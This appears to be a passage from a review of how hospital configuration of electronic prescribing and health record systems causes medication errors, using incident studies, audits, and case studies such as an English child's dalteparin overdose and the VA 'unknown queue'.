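Many incident studies use a classification that Magrabi and colleagues developed from real incidents. It separates human from technical problems, divides technical problems into hardware and software, and counts system configuration as a software problem. One incident can fall into several categories.

Jabin and Pan (2023), in *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, applied it to 45 health IT incidents reported to a Swedish national authority between June 2019 and December 2021. They found a software problem in 31 and classed seven of those (22.6%) as system configuration. This is the highest direct figure for configuration in these studies, but it rests on few cases, and the individual incidents give reasons to doubt it.

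In four of the seven, staff thought information was missing from a record, such as the names of a student's guardians, but the system had been deliberately set to hide it to comply with privacy law. The other three look more like faults, and Jabin and Pan classed all three as having harmed a patient or caused an adverse event. In one, a patient's expired prescriptions did not appear during a care session, and staff thought they were missing. In another, the number of beds exceeded what a regional server could handle, and the system gave no warning. In the third, three patients' reports went missing because of a rule for checking dates. The remedy was a software update, so the vendor may have been responsible.

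Two incidents in other categories may also be configuration failures. One involved incorrect information sent from a patient's record, and was fixed by reconfiguring part of the system. In the other, someone in a Swedish region ran a faulty script that deleted prescriptions. Excluding the four privacy cases leaves 27 software incidents, of which three (11%) to five (19%) could be configuration failures. The descriptions are too brief to show who controlled the settings, so even the lower figure is uncertain.

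Larger collections of reports are less informative about configuration. *An Analysis of Incident Reports Related to Electronic Medication Management* (2024) covers 444 reports from three hospitals over ten years. It groups the underlying conditions into those involving users (207 reports), the organisation (200) and the design of the system (184), and a report could cite more than one. A badly chosen default could plausibly count as either design or organisation, so neither figure can be used as an estimate of configuration problems.

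*IT-Related Medication Incidents* (2014), from the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, summarises a Dutch study of 4,161 medication incidents, about one in six of which involved IT. The study also drew on Magrabi's classification. In the first half of 2016, hospitals and other facilities in Pennsylvania filed 889 medication-error reports that listed health IT as a factor. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory breaks them down by the system involved, most often the one for ordering medicines (448 reports). That breakdown doesn't separate the causes, because an ordering system can fail because of its settings, its code or its user.

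The table below compares the studies. Where a study has no separate figure for configuration, the last column gives what its broader categories allow.

| Source | Period | Denominator | What counts as a configuration fault | Number and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues | About 18 weeks after launch | 493 system-related prescribing errors | A mistake in a prewritten order | 8 (1.6%) |
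| Raban and colleagues, four-year study | 2016, 2017 and 2020 | 428 technology-related prescribing errors | Incorrect configuration, malfunction or missing function | Below the four most common causes |
| *High-risk medicines and technology-related prescribing errors in 2 pediatric hospitals* | 2020 | 1,589 errors with high-risk medicines | Included among all technology-related errors | At most 378 (23.8%) |
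| Jabin and Pan | June 2019 to December 2021 | 31 software incidents | "System configuration" in Magrabi's classification | 7 (22.6%); 3 to 5 of 27 after review |
| *An Analysis of Incident Reports Related to Electronic Medication Management* | 2010 to 2019 | 444 incident reports | Spread across design and organisation | Design 184 (41%), organisation 200 (45%), overlapping |
| Dutch study summarised by ECRI | March 2010 to February 2011 | 4,161 medication incidents | Included among all IT-related incidents | At most about 1 in 6 |

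The percentages can't be averaged because the denominators differ. Seven of 31 is a share of incidents already traced to software. The Dutch figure is a share of all reported medication incidents, including many that involved no computer.

They also can't be compared directly with the collection of 68 alert malfunctions, in which local staff were responsible for 46% to 79%. The researchers who compiled that collection started from broken rules, while the Australian pharmacists started from wrong prescriptions. One broken rule can affect thousands of patients or none, but a doctor's slip in a menu usually affects one order. So configuration can cause most broken rules but only a small share of prescribing errors.

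### Errors that nobody reports

Staff can report only what they notice. In the 2013 audit, the records showed that someone had detected 66 of the 493 system-related errors (13.4%) before the pharmacists did. The audit alone found eight of the 11 potentially serious errors. In one of these eight, a doctor meant to stop warfarin, a blood thinner, but stopped the order for its target range instead, and the patient received a dose.

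That much missing data could distort the configuration share, which was 1.6% in the audit, in either direction. If the hospitals had relied on reports, and staff had reported all 66 errors they detected, the share would have ranged from 0% if none of the eight faulty order sentences was among them to 12% if all eight were.

Underreporting is probably worse for configuration than for most other causes, because users seldom notice a missing alert. Even when staff report an error, they may not know that a setting contributed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that most incident-reporting systems have no standard field for recording which record system was involved or how the user操作 it. The review also describes an analysis by Magrabi and colleagues of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that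 record systems contributed to a substantial proportion of serious medication incidents. It adds that the true figure is probably higher, because reports tend to understate the role of technology.

Audits don't depend on voluntary reporting, but they miss errors that look reasonable in the chart. If a doctor picks the wrong drug from a menu and it happens to suit the patient's condition, a pharmacist reading the chart can't detect the mistake. The same would be true of an order sentence with a plausible but wrong dose.

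### When a setting makes a user error likely

Classifying an error by what the user did can hide the setting that led to it. In the 2013 audit, a medicine ordered once a day had a default first dose at 8:00, so if a doctor ordered an antibiotic at 15:00 and left the default alone, the patient would not get the first dose until the next morning. Westbrook and colleagues counted 43 errors in which the doctor had failed to change a default time or date, and classed them as failures to complete a new task. The later classification puts such cases under editing errors. Both labels describe what the doctor did, but hospital staff could change at least some of these defaults and did so after the study.

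If a fraction *r* of the 43 errors belongs to configuration, then its share of system-related errors is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{8 + 43r}{493}$$

The table shows how far configuration's share could rise if other user errors were reclassified as configuration errors. The share is the original 1.6% if none are reclassified (*r* = 0), 6.0% if half are, and 10.3% if all are.

| Errors attributed to configuration | Total | Share of 493 |
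|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in order sentences | 8 | 1.6% |
| Also unchanged default times and dates | 51 | 10.3% |
| Also 59 timing errors made while editing MedChart orders | 110 | 22.3% |
| Also all wrong choices from menus | 324 | 65.7% |

The last row is far too high to be realistic. Local staff moved some frequently used items to the top of long menus after the study, so they had some control over wrong choices. In one case, a doctor who wanted nystatin mouth drops picked the skin cream, which was at the top of a long list. But moving one item up moves another down, and may only change which mistake is common. Most of the wrong choices occurred with MedChart, whose design required more choices from menus. Its vendor later changed the software to encourage doctors to use prewritten orders. This suggests that the wrong choices were due more to the product than to local settings.

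The third row is also doubtful. Most of those 59 errors arose when doctors changed a default time incorrectly. A better default might have made some of these changes unnecessary, but the doctors had at least noticed the setting.

Unchanged defaults are the strongest candidates for reclassification, though probably not all 43 qualify. Question 3 of the attribution test requires a better alternative, and the obvious ones have drawbacks. Starting every medicine as soon as the doctor orders it would fix the antibiotic case, but a patient who had already taken that day's tablet at home could get a second dose. Leaving the time blank would force the doctor to choose, but would add typing to every order. Different defaults for different medicines would probably prevent many of the errors, but the audit did not test any alternative. The doctor also shares some of the fault for not checking the time,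 although trials suggest that doctors often don't notice when defaults influence them.

A range of about 2% to 10% is therefore reasonable for these two hospitals, which corresponds to an average of 1 to 8 errors per 100 admissions. The hospitals differed widely, with 5 to 22 errors per 100 admissions at the Cerner hospital and 0 to 3 at the MedChart hospital. The audit covered only a few wards at each hospital soon after launch, and staff later corrected all eight order sentences, so the range is weak evidence about hospitals today. It also excludes missing alerts.

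### Tests with simulated orders

Testers can find missing warnings more easily by trying to trigger them. In a simulated-order test, a tester enters an unsafe prescription for an invented patient and records whether the system warns, blocks the order or does nothing. The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that rates hospitals, runs such a test. Raban and colleagues cite American studies by Chaparro, Holmgren and others as evidence that periodic testing can help hospitals prevent more errors.

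Because many hospitals take the same test, researchers can also compare those that bought the same product. If the vendor's software determined the result, hospitals with the same version should all get about the same score. The total variation in scores splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between vendors} + \text{average variance within vendors}$$

In an invented example, three hospitals that use vendor A's product have scores of 50%, 60% and 70%, and three that use vendor B's have scores of 60%, 70% and 80%. The vendor averages are 60% and 70%. The variance between vendors is 25 and the variance among hospitals with the same vendor is about 67, so the choice of vendor explains 27% of the total. The other 73% comes from differences between hospitals with the same product.

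Local configuration is an obvious source of such differences. The children's hospital that checked interactions only at the most severe level would fail a test order with a moderate interaction, while a hospital using the same software with a lower severity threshold would pass. Test orders are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a fault.

But the remainder doesn't measure configuration alone. Hospitals may use different versions of the product, drug databases or optional modules. Staff may interpret the test instructions differently, and a test with few orders will produce some differences by chance. A hospital may also have deliberately switched off a warning because its pharmacists catch the problem later, in which case a low score doesn't mean patients are at greater risk.

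Some of the share attributed to the vendor can also come from configuration. If most of a vendor's customers leave its suggested settings unchanged, a poor suggestion lowers all their scores and looks like a weakness of the product. And if large hospitals with many analysts tend to buy from one vendor, some of that vendor's apparent advantage comes from its customers' staff. The differences that remain among customers of the same vendor are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the effect of local choices. A stronger test would run the same simulated orders at one hospital before and after it changes a single setting.

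Raban and colleagues ran a simulation at the children's hospital in 2021, five years after the system's launch. Pharmacists entered all 428 technology-related errors into a test copy of the system to see whether it now protected against them. It did for 140 (33%). For 99 of those, the protection was guidance, such as a prewritten order suited to the patient's condition. Another 30 triggered a warning that doctors could dismiss without giving a reason, one triggered a warning that required a reason, and only 10 were blocked.

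About two thirds of the errors could probably have happened again in the same way. The other 288 were not all configuration failures. Some would need new functions from the vendor, and the researchers warn against adding pop-ups for all of them, because doctors already override so many. An alert for duplicate prescriptions, for example, would fire constantly on harmless orders and still miss a medicine that another doctor had written on a paper chart.

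### ECRI's collection of AI errors

Nearly all of these studies concern ordinary prescribing software. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools and AI-enabled devices used in patient care. It asked clinicians and health systems across the United States to report these problems, which its staff investigate. A near miss is an error caught before it reaches a patient, so the reports could reveal some faults before they cause harm.

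ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reports that 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision, and 35% were unsure. The tools they encountered most often were programs that draft notes from patient conversations (37%), followed by decision support in the record system and chatbots for clinicians (31% each).

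The survey shows how much hospitals don't know about their AI errors, but like the survey of medical information officers, it can't give an error rate. The reporting network will have the same weakness as older ones unless researchers also learn how often hospitals use each tool. To show whether configuration was at fault, a report would need to include the model version, the threshold and other settings in use at the time, and whether the hospital had departed from the vendor's suggestions. A clinician who sees a wrong output usually won't know any of this, so the hospital's configuration staff would have to add it.

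In November 2026, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and was looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate them after deployment. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. Following a known group of hospitals could supply the denominator that voluntary reports lack, if the hospitals also record their settings.

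## Case studies of health record rollouts

Audits and incident reports usually list one cause for each error. Official investigators can spend more than a year on a single failure, working out which settings were in place, who chose them and what everyone did next. Case studies are therefore the best evidence of how a configuration problem gets past the people who are supposed to catch it.

### An adult dose on a children's ward

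In March 2020, doctors at an English hospital decided to treat a blood clot in a four-year-old girl's leg with dalteparin, a blood thinner. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes what followed. HSIB was England's national investigator of patient safety incidents.

A girl weighing 15.2 kg needed 100 units of a drug per kilogram twice a day, or 1,520 units per dose. A junior doctor rounded this down to 1,500 but entered a prescription for 15,000. Nurses gave her that dose five times over a weekend, and on Monday a scan showed new bleeding in her brain. Her family says she has been unable to walk or speak since. She had already had strokes and bleeding in the brain, so nobody can say how much of her disability comes from the overdose, but the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) concluded that it contributed to the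 new bleed.

The NHS trust that runs the hospital had used its electronic prescribing system on adult wards since 2012. In May 2019, the girl's heart ward became the first children's area to get it. The trust's staff had set up prewritten prescriptions in two places, a "quick list" for adults and a set of protocols for children. They never finished a children's protocol for dalteparin because the software could not round a dose that fell between two standard ones. Doctors were supposed to pick the plain product and enter the dose themselves.

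The junior doctor's screen showed only the adult quick list for dalteparin. He chose a prefilled syringe of 15,000 units, and the system copied 15,000 into the dose field. He meant to change it to 1,500, but the higher figure stayed in the prescription. No alert appeared because the trust had not set one up for dalteparin. The trust told HSIB that such alerts were difficult because staff first had to agree on how to record patients' weights. The system also had a dose calculator, but it needed the girl's weight, which nobody had entered. The doctor said he had never heard of anyone using the calculator.

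Clinicians had expected more protection from the system than it gave them. One told investigators that after you enter a weight and a dose, "the system should say this doesn't add up". HSIB found that few of the clinical staff realised that alerts depended on how their own trust had configured the system.

Several people then looked at the prescription. A pharmacist who was short of time noticed the "15" and skipped her usual calculation. Nurses repeatedly questioned the dose, and one called it "whacking". But the doctor had typed "as per discussion with haematology" in a comment box. He or she was referring to the treatment plan, but the nurses thought specialists had approved the dose. They could also see that a pharmacist had reviewed it. HSIB's human factors adviser counted seven successive checks and said they were not independent because they all relied on the same electronic record.

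The new system also removed a useful clue by printing all pharmacy worksheets on white paper. They used to be pink for children and yellow for adults. The nurse who finally caught the error noticed on Sunday night that the girl's box of dalteparin had a purple band instead of the usual orange. After the girl vomited blood, the nurse went back and checked the dose.

### Applying the attribution test to the overdose

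HSIB attributes the adult doses on the ward to "trust-level configuration", and the attribution test mostly supports this. The trust controlled both the quick lists and the dose alerts, and HSIB describes no fault in how the software displayed them.

Better settings may not have been available. Another trust with the same system told HSIB that it could not safely separate the adult and children's quick lists, because the search screen showed all of them together. Checking every dose was also difficult. At one hospital HSIB visited, the purchased dose checks could cover only 30% of medicines, so staff wrote their own rules for the ten they prescribed most.

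But the trust had the simpler option of keeping dalteparin on paper charts, which the ward still used for medicines with variable doses because the system could not handle them safely. Errors on paper were one of the trust's reasons for switching, but a paper chart would not have filled in an adult dose. A crude upper limit might also have worked. The nurse who caught the error said she rarely gave more than 5,000 units, so a warning above that level on this ward would have flagged the 15,000-unit dose without anyone entering a weight. HSIB does not say whether the software allowed a limit for one ward.

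The overdose was therefore a configuration failure, but the product and its users also contributed. The software could not round doses, the doctor left the wrong number in place, and the pharmacist did not do the calculation.

It is less clear who chose the settings. The trust had borrowed another trust's configuration for its pilot. Staff then had to rebuild the test copy's prescriptions and protocols in the live system, and some features they had tested did not carry over. The ward may therefore have been using a combination of settings that nobody had deliberately chosen. HSIB could not establish whether the trust had reassessed the system's safety before extending it to children.

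### An overdose despite two alerts

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the system did warn about an overdose, and the patient still received it. Robert Wachter, a doctor there, tells the story in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). In 2013 a 16-year-old patient was due to take one tablet of an antibiotic containing 160 mg of the ingredient that determines the dose. He weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital required doses per kilogram for children under 40 kg. His doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the unit on the screen was milligrams per kilogram:

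$$160 \text{ mg/kg} \times 38.6 \text{ kg} = 6{,}176 \text{ mg} \approx 38.5 \text{ tablets}$$

The doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed an overdose alert. A robot packed the tablets, and a nurse gave the patient all of them after the bar code scanner confirmed that they matched the order. He had a seizure but survived.

The rule on units was a local choice with a sensible reason behind it, since most children's doses depend on weight. The doctor also made a plain mistake. This case suggests that an alert might not have saved the girl in England. A setting that blocks an extreme dose is more dependable than an alert. HSIB saw a system from a different manufacturer that would have stopped a prescription like hers unless someone deliberately overrode the block.

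### The Veterans Affairs "unknown queue"

In both overdoses, several people saw the wrong dose before the patient received it. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), thousands of orders went to a place where no clinician could see them. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigated the problem in *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022).

The VA switched on its new Oracle Cerner record system at its first site, the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, on 24 October 2020. A doctor ordering a follow-up appointment or a scan had to choose a location from a drop-down menu. The menu listed every location, but each kind of order worked only with certain ones. If the doctor chose a location that did not match the order, the system accepted the order as successful and sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The system warned neither the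 doctor nor the service meant to provide the care.

Patients helped to expose the problem within four days. Some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, and a radiology technician reported the missing orders. The next day Oracle Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 others. Fixing the cause took much longer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | A technician reports lost orders |
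| June 2021 | VA begins reviewing patients for harm |
| September 2021 | Oracle Cerner removes the unmatched locations from the menu |
| February 2022 | The system begins to warn doctors who choose an unmatched location |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the orders in the queue themselves |

By June 2021 the queue had received 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others. VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 orders and identified 149 cases of harm: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Two weeks after the missed date, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him.

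VA's severity ratings may understate some of the harm. One case rated "minor" involved a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for an appointment about managing it. By then, doctors had newly diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. The delay may not have caused the kidney disease, but the rating still seems low. VA OIG did not independently check VA's data.

### Who was responsible for the queue

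Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, disputed much of the report. He wrote that orders go unfilled mainly because of "human error", such as a typing mistake, and that the backlog was a failure of process, not technology, shared by VA and Cerner. He also objected to counting the radiology orders, which he said came from walk-in patients and were not really unfilled. VA OIG replied that staff still had to deal with each one. The figure of 2,512 is the safer measure of care that may not have happened.

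The claim of human error fails on question 4 of the attribution test, which is whether users responded reasonably to what the system showed. The menu listed the wrong locations and then confirmed the order. VA's old record system would have rejected it.

The menu was a configuration failure. According to VA OIG, Oracle Cerner was responsible for matching orders to locations, so the error was the integrator's rather than that of VA's own analysts. Remy in effect concedes the point, saying that VA found "configuration and location changes that should have been made previously". The lack of a warning looks more like a product flaw, because VA had to wait for Oracle Cerner to add one. Leaving the queue unwatched was an organisational failure that no change to the menu would have fixed.

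It is still unclear who approved the queue, an optional feature that was inactive in the federal version of the software before May 2020. According to a document Oracle Cerner produced, a VA leader approved it in January 2020. But that leader and the leader's supervisor both told VA OIG they had not known about the queue before launch, and VA could not find the email that supposedly recorded the approval. A hospital that wants to learn from a bad setting needs a clearer record of who approved it.

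The corrections helped a great deal in Spokane, where the average number of orders in the queue fell from 1,221 in December 2020 to 28 in May 2022, according to Remy. VA OIG found 522 orders in the queue on 23 June 2022, but these came from six medical centers. The problem may have shrunk at the first site while growing as VA added others. Local leaders in the Pacific Northwest still wanted to keep the queue because, once staff knew how to use it, it caught orders that might otherwise disappear.

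Staff at Spokane spent about 165 hours over six months monitoring and clearing the queue, in addition to nearly 600 hours reviewing and re-entering the earlier orders.

The queue was only one of 60 safety concerns a VA team had identified by late 2021. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Case (2024) described another, in which changes to a patient's list of current medicines often did not show up at the next appointment. VA leaders knew in 2021 that users were struggling, but they still chose to introduce the system at four more medical centers. After it reached Columbus in April 2022, inspectors found that safety problems VA had already identified remained. A configuration fault at the first site of a national rollout is therefore more serious than the same fault at a single hospital, because the organisation may copy it to other sites before anyone fixes it.

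### Three children's hospitals, one vendor, opposite results

The cases of the overdoses and the unknown queue all start from a known failure. Researchers at three American children's hospitals instead compared death rates before and after their hospitals introduced computerized order entry, in which doctors enter orders for medicines and tests on a computer rather than on paper. All three hospitals bought the system from Cerner.

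The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh went first, in October 2002, and switched over the whole hospital in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 died. Afterwards, 36 of 548 died, about 21 more than the roughly 15 deaths expected at the old rate.

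The raw figures imply that the odds of death were about 2.4 times as high after the change. When Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that affect mortality, the ratio rose to 3.28 (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, or to the later children being sicker, at least on the factors the researchers measured.

Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same product in 2003, after leaders from the two hospitals worked together on what to do differently. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in the Seattle hospital's intensive care unit. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford followed in 2007 and reported 20% lower mortality.

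| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2002 | 2003 | Autumn 2007 |
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | Inpatients across the hospital |
| Follow-up after launch | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Deaths | 2.80% before, 6.57% after | No change | 20% lower after adjustment |

Delay is the most plausible explanation for the Pittsburgh deaths. Before the change, staff could write orders while a transferred child was still on the way. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. That wait could matter a great deal for a child who needs medicine within minutes.

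Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list four other changes from the Pittsburgh paper. The hospital moved medicine dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, nurses and doctors were further apart while doctors entered orders, staff roles changed throughout the hospital, and doctors began ordering by computer. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) adds that Pittsburgh lacked working order sets, the prewritten groups of orders that let a doctor request everything for a common emergency at once.

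Seattle handled several of these things differently, by using standardised order sets to save time, keeping a way to get medicines outside the computer system in an emergency, and telling doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Order sets are configuration, and so is a rule that blocks orders before a patient arrives, if the hospital could have changed it, but moving a pharmacy is not.

In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Christopher Longhurst, chief medical information officer at Stanford's hospital, said that the hospital had customised Cerner's product heavily. Stanford reported that urgent medicines, scans and laboratory results arrived significantly faster after the launch. Harm from medicines, which hospitals usually buy such systems to reduce, did not change significantly. In Pittsburgh, an earlier study had found that harm from medicines fell after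 the launch, according to The Hospitalist. A hospital that tracked only this harm would therefore have considered the Pittsburgh rollout a success.

### Why these comparisons cannot settle the cause

Careful implementation may well save lives, and hasty implementation may well cause deaths, but the contrast between the three hospitals cannot establish this. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts to comment on the Pittsburgh and Seattle papers and called the two studies "almost non-comparable".

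One reason is that the studies covered different patients. Children who arrive by emergency transfer are the most likely to be harmed by a delay in ordering. If Stanford had had the same problem, a rise in deaths among its transferred children might not have shown up in the hospital-wide average.

The studies also differ in timing. Longhurst said that the whole increase in Pittsburgh came from the first three months after launch. Seattle's figures cover 13 months, so a short early rise would have had much less effect on the average, and Pittsburgh's five months might have looked less alarming as part of a longer study. Pittsburgh's five months also fell mainly in winter, when children's illnesses differ from those in the rest of the year, while its 13 months of data from before the change covered every season.

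Other improvements could explain part of Stanford's result. The hospital had introduced rapid response teams in 2005, and *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that mortality fell after that as well as after the new system. The comparison period began in 2001, before those teams existed, which would exaggerate the later fall unless the adjustment fully removed the teams' effect. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010) acknowledges that other initiatives may have contributed. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 0.8% fall to a 40% fall.

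The main difficulty, which even perfect adjustment for such trends would not remove, is that each hospital changed its software, settings, staff roles and routines at about the same time. A before-and-after study can therefore measure only their combined effect. Comparing the hospitals does not separate the effects either, because there are only three and they differed in too many ways. Other studies had similar results to Seattle's but do not solve this problem. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* found no change in mortality in an emergency department, and describes a study of 1,291 children in intensive care that also found none. The researchers in that study thought that tailoring the system to each unit may have helped, but they had no untailored units for comparison.

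The Pittsburgh hospital switched everything in six days, which gave its staff little time to adapt and left no part of the hospital for comparison. A hospital could learn much more by introducing a system one unit at a time in random order. It could also give some units order sets from the start and others later, though few doctors would agree to that after what happened in Pittsburgh.

The cause of the Pittsburgh deaths is undetermined under the attribution test. The rule about waiting for patients is a good candidate, but nobody changed that rule alone and measured mortality again.

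### Investigators and the causes they find

One objection to all these cases is that investigators tend to find whatever cause they look for, and there is some support for it here. HSIB examined electronic prescribing and found configuration problems, among many others. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Better pharmacist access needed to stop paediatric drug errors, concludes report* covers the same investigation as a story about the shortage of pharmacists at weekends. The trust's review explained the nurses' part as "confirmation bias" and named the system's unsuitability for children as a root cause of the prescribing error.

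Accounts of the Pittsburgh rollout differ in a similar way. Joseph Carcillo, a critical care doctor and one of the researchers, told Relias Media's *Study* that he would call the technology "not ready for prime time". Longhurst, who helped lead Stanford's rollout, said "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". Sittig, Ash and colleagues, who work on clinical information systems, warn against focusing only on the technology in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation…"* (2006) and point to organisation and workflow. They may all be right, but each explanation fits the speaker's profession.

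The objection is weaker where someone tested the explanation. Lost orders in Spokane fell steeply after Oracle Cerner removed the mismatched locations from the menu and staff began checking the queue every day. That is better evidence than an investigator's opinion, although it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to each change. HSIB also watched demonstrations at other trusts, so it did not have to rely only on staff who already knew the outcome. It concluded that those trusts' settings might have prevented the girl's overdose.

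Several explanations can also be true at once. A different quick list, a pharmacist on the ward on Saturday, or a comment box without the reassuring note might each have prevented the girl's overdose. If any one of these would have been enough, it makes no sense to blame configuration for a third of the failure. The same applies to the percentages in audits and incident studies, where another team could agree on what happened and still reasonably pick a different cause.

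Cases like these are also a poor guide to how often configuration causes harm, because people investigate failures that look serious. VA OIG chose the unknown queue because VA ranked it among the three most dangerous of its 60 concerns. HSIB investigated the overdose after a child had a brain bleed. A tenfold error that a pharmacist quickly corrects would probably not lead to a national investigation.

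In tests at the girl's hospital and others, HSIB investigators found that staff could enter potentially fatal doses without triggering an alert. This is weak evidence that the problem extended beyond one trust, because HSIB gathered information from only four trusts and chose two of them for their advanced digital systems. How often patients are harmed through this gap also depends on how often doctors enter such doses and how often a colleague notices, neither of which HSIB measured.

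## Interviews and field studies of the people who configure

Investigators usually meet configuration staff after a failure, when records are missing and everyone knows the outcome. Interviews and fieldwork can show how these staff work on ordinary days. Most research mentions them only as an unnamed analyst who edited a rule. Researchers have interviewed informaticians, committee members and executives several times, but few of those interviewees enter the settings themselves.

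### Why one hospital has so many alerts

Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital between September 2023 and March 2024. Fifteen were clinicians who receive alerts. The others were four governance committee members (two pharmacists and two nurses), two clinical leads, and one employee of the information systems team that builds and maintains the alerts.

The governance members described a strong preference for too many alerts over too few. One recalled arguing with "the patient safety folks" and said the balance favored the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another described colleagues who don't trust clinicians to act without a pop-up and who fear a safety incident or a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. New alerts often follow an incident or a new regulation.

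In terms of the threshold rule, these colleagues treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm. That may be right for any one alert, but false alarms also make other alerts less effective. Clinicians told Khan and Schnipper that after enough false pop-ups, they override most pop-ups, including the good ones. A committee that considers one request at a time sees the benefit of the new alert but overlooks this harm.

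This account of the safety leaders' motives is second-hand, because the study lists none of them as participants. If interviewed, they might have described incidents that an alert would have prevented.

Hospitals also turn to pop-ups because they cost less. One participant gave the example of medication reconciliation, in which staff compare a patient's lists of medicines for discrepancies. The hospital could hire and train pharmacy technicians to do it well, but an alert telling doctors they haven't finished it is cheaper. Pop-ups are also easier to build in the record system than many quieter forms of advice.

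According to Khan and Schnipper, most of the hospital's current alerts came in bundles from outside vendors, which did not rank them by importance. Hospitals can change some of these alerts, but often don't after the first installation. Under the attribution test, a bad vendor default that the hospital could have changed still counts as a configuration failure. But there may be no local decision to examine, because nobody at the hospital considered the default.

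### Slow changes and few retirements

The information systems employee judged alerts by whether they fire as intended and whether people use them. The employee called an alert that users accept even 20% of the time "a really good BPA" (best practice advisory, Epic's name for such an alert). Khan and Schnipper conclude that the wider administration looks only at whether alerts fire as intended, so an alert can count as a success without changing anyone's care.

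An acceptance rate of 20% is not necessarily bad. In the blood pressure trial, doctors overrode most of the alerts and still treated more patients. But the figure shows how low expectations have become, and acceptance rates don't measure whether patients benefit.

Each month the team reviews alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less. The Mayo Clinic's suicide-assessment alert might have escaped such a review, since nurses acted on it 2% of the time. To change or retire an alert, the team goes back to the committee that approved it, which is often reluctant. The hospital retires between zero and two alerts a month out of thousands. Even two a month from a pool of only 2,000 would be about 1% a year.

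Which alerts a hospital retires matters more than how many, because a few pop-ups can produce a large share of the overrides, as they did at Mayo. Retiring two alerts a month could achieve a lot if the hospital started with those that interrupt people most.

Updates are slow too. When the hospital changed its policy on contrast dye for scans, someone had to compare the new policy with the existing alerts, which took months. Meanwhile, an alert could have been recommending the old policy. Committees meet monthly and may refer a question to another committee. The information systems employee admitted that "we've probably slacked a bit" in reviewing alerts after launch, and blamed a lack of time.

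One clinical lead said that the person who requested an alert is usually absent when the team designs it, so the team has to work out what problem the alert was supposed to solve. This is a plausible source of conceptualization errors, the second most common cause in the collection of 68 malfunctions.

All of this evidence comes from one hospital, and only one interviewee was on the building team. The researchers emailed about 444 clinicians, of whom four agreed to be interviewed, and found the other 11 through colleagues. But seven of the nine committee members, clinical leads and information systems staff they invited agreed. The researchers interviewed few people in this second group because they invited few, so a study of analysts should be feasible.

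### Who speaks for the analysts

*A survey of extant organizational and computational setups for deploying predictive models* draws on interviews with 21 people at 20 American academic medical centres, held between February and May 2020. It sorts the centres by how they found, built and introduced predictive models.

| Arrangement | Centres | Who identifies the need | Who builds the model | Who puts it into use |
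|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized translation | 10 | Individual researchers | Clinicians and research groups | IT department |
| IT-led | 2 | Committees, guided by what vendors offer | An outside company | IT department |
| Dedicated AI team | 8 | Staff, through proposals and tickets | The team's own researchers | The AI team with the IT department |

The IT department helps deploy the model in all three arrangements, but hardly anyone from that level took part. The interviewees were six chiefs, vice presidents or heads; nine directors; four professors; a fellow; and a senior data scientist. They could describe who is supposed to do the work, but were less likely to know how an analyst chooses a value that the specification leaves out.

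The researchers expect decentralized projects to be the most likely to be abandoned, because a research group may not be able to organise years of maintenance. This is reasonable, but they did not follow the projects to check. They also found their centres through conference papers and publications on machine learning, which favours places with research groups. A community hospital that buys its models would probably look more like the IT-led type, and the survey includes only two examples of that type.

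Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed people closer to the configuration work for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Ten of the 21 were clinical informaticians. The others were computer scientists, clinicians, and specialists in law, policy or ethics, and all 21 did some academic research.

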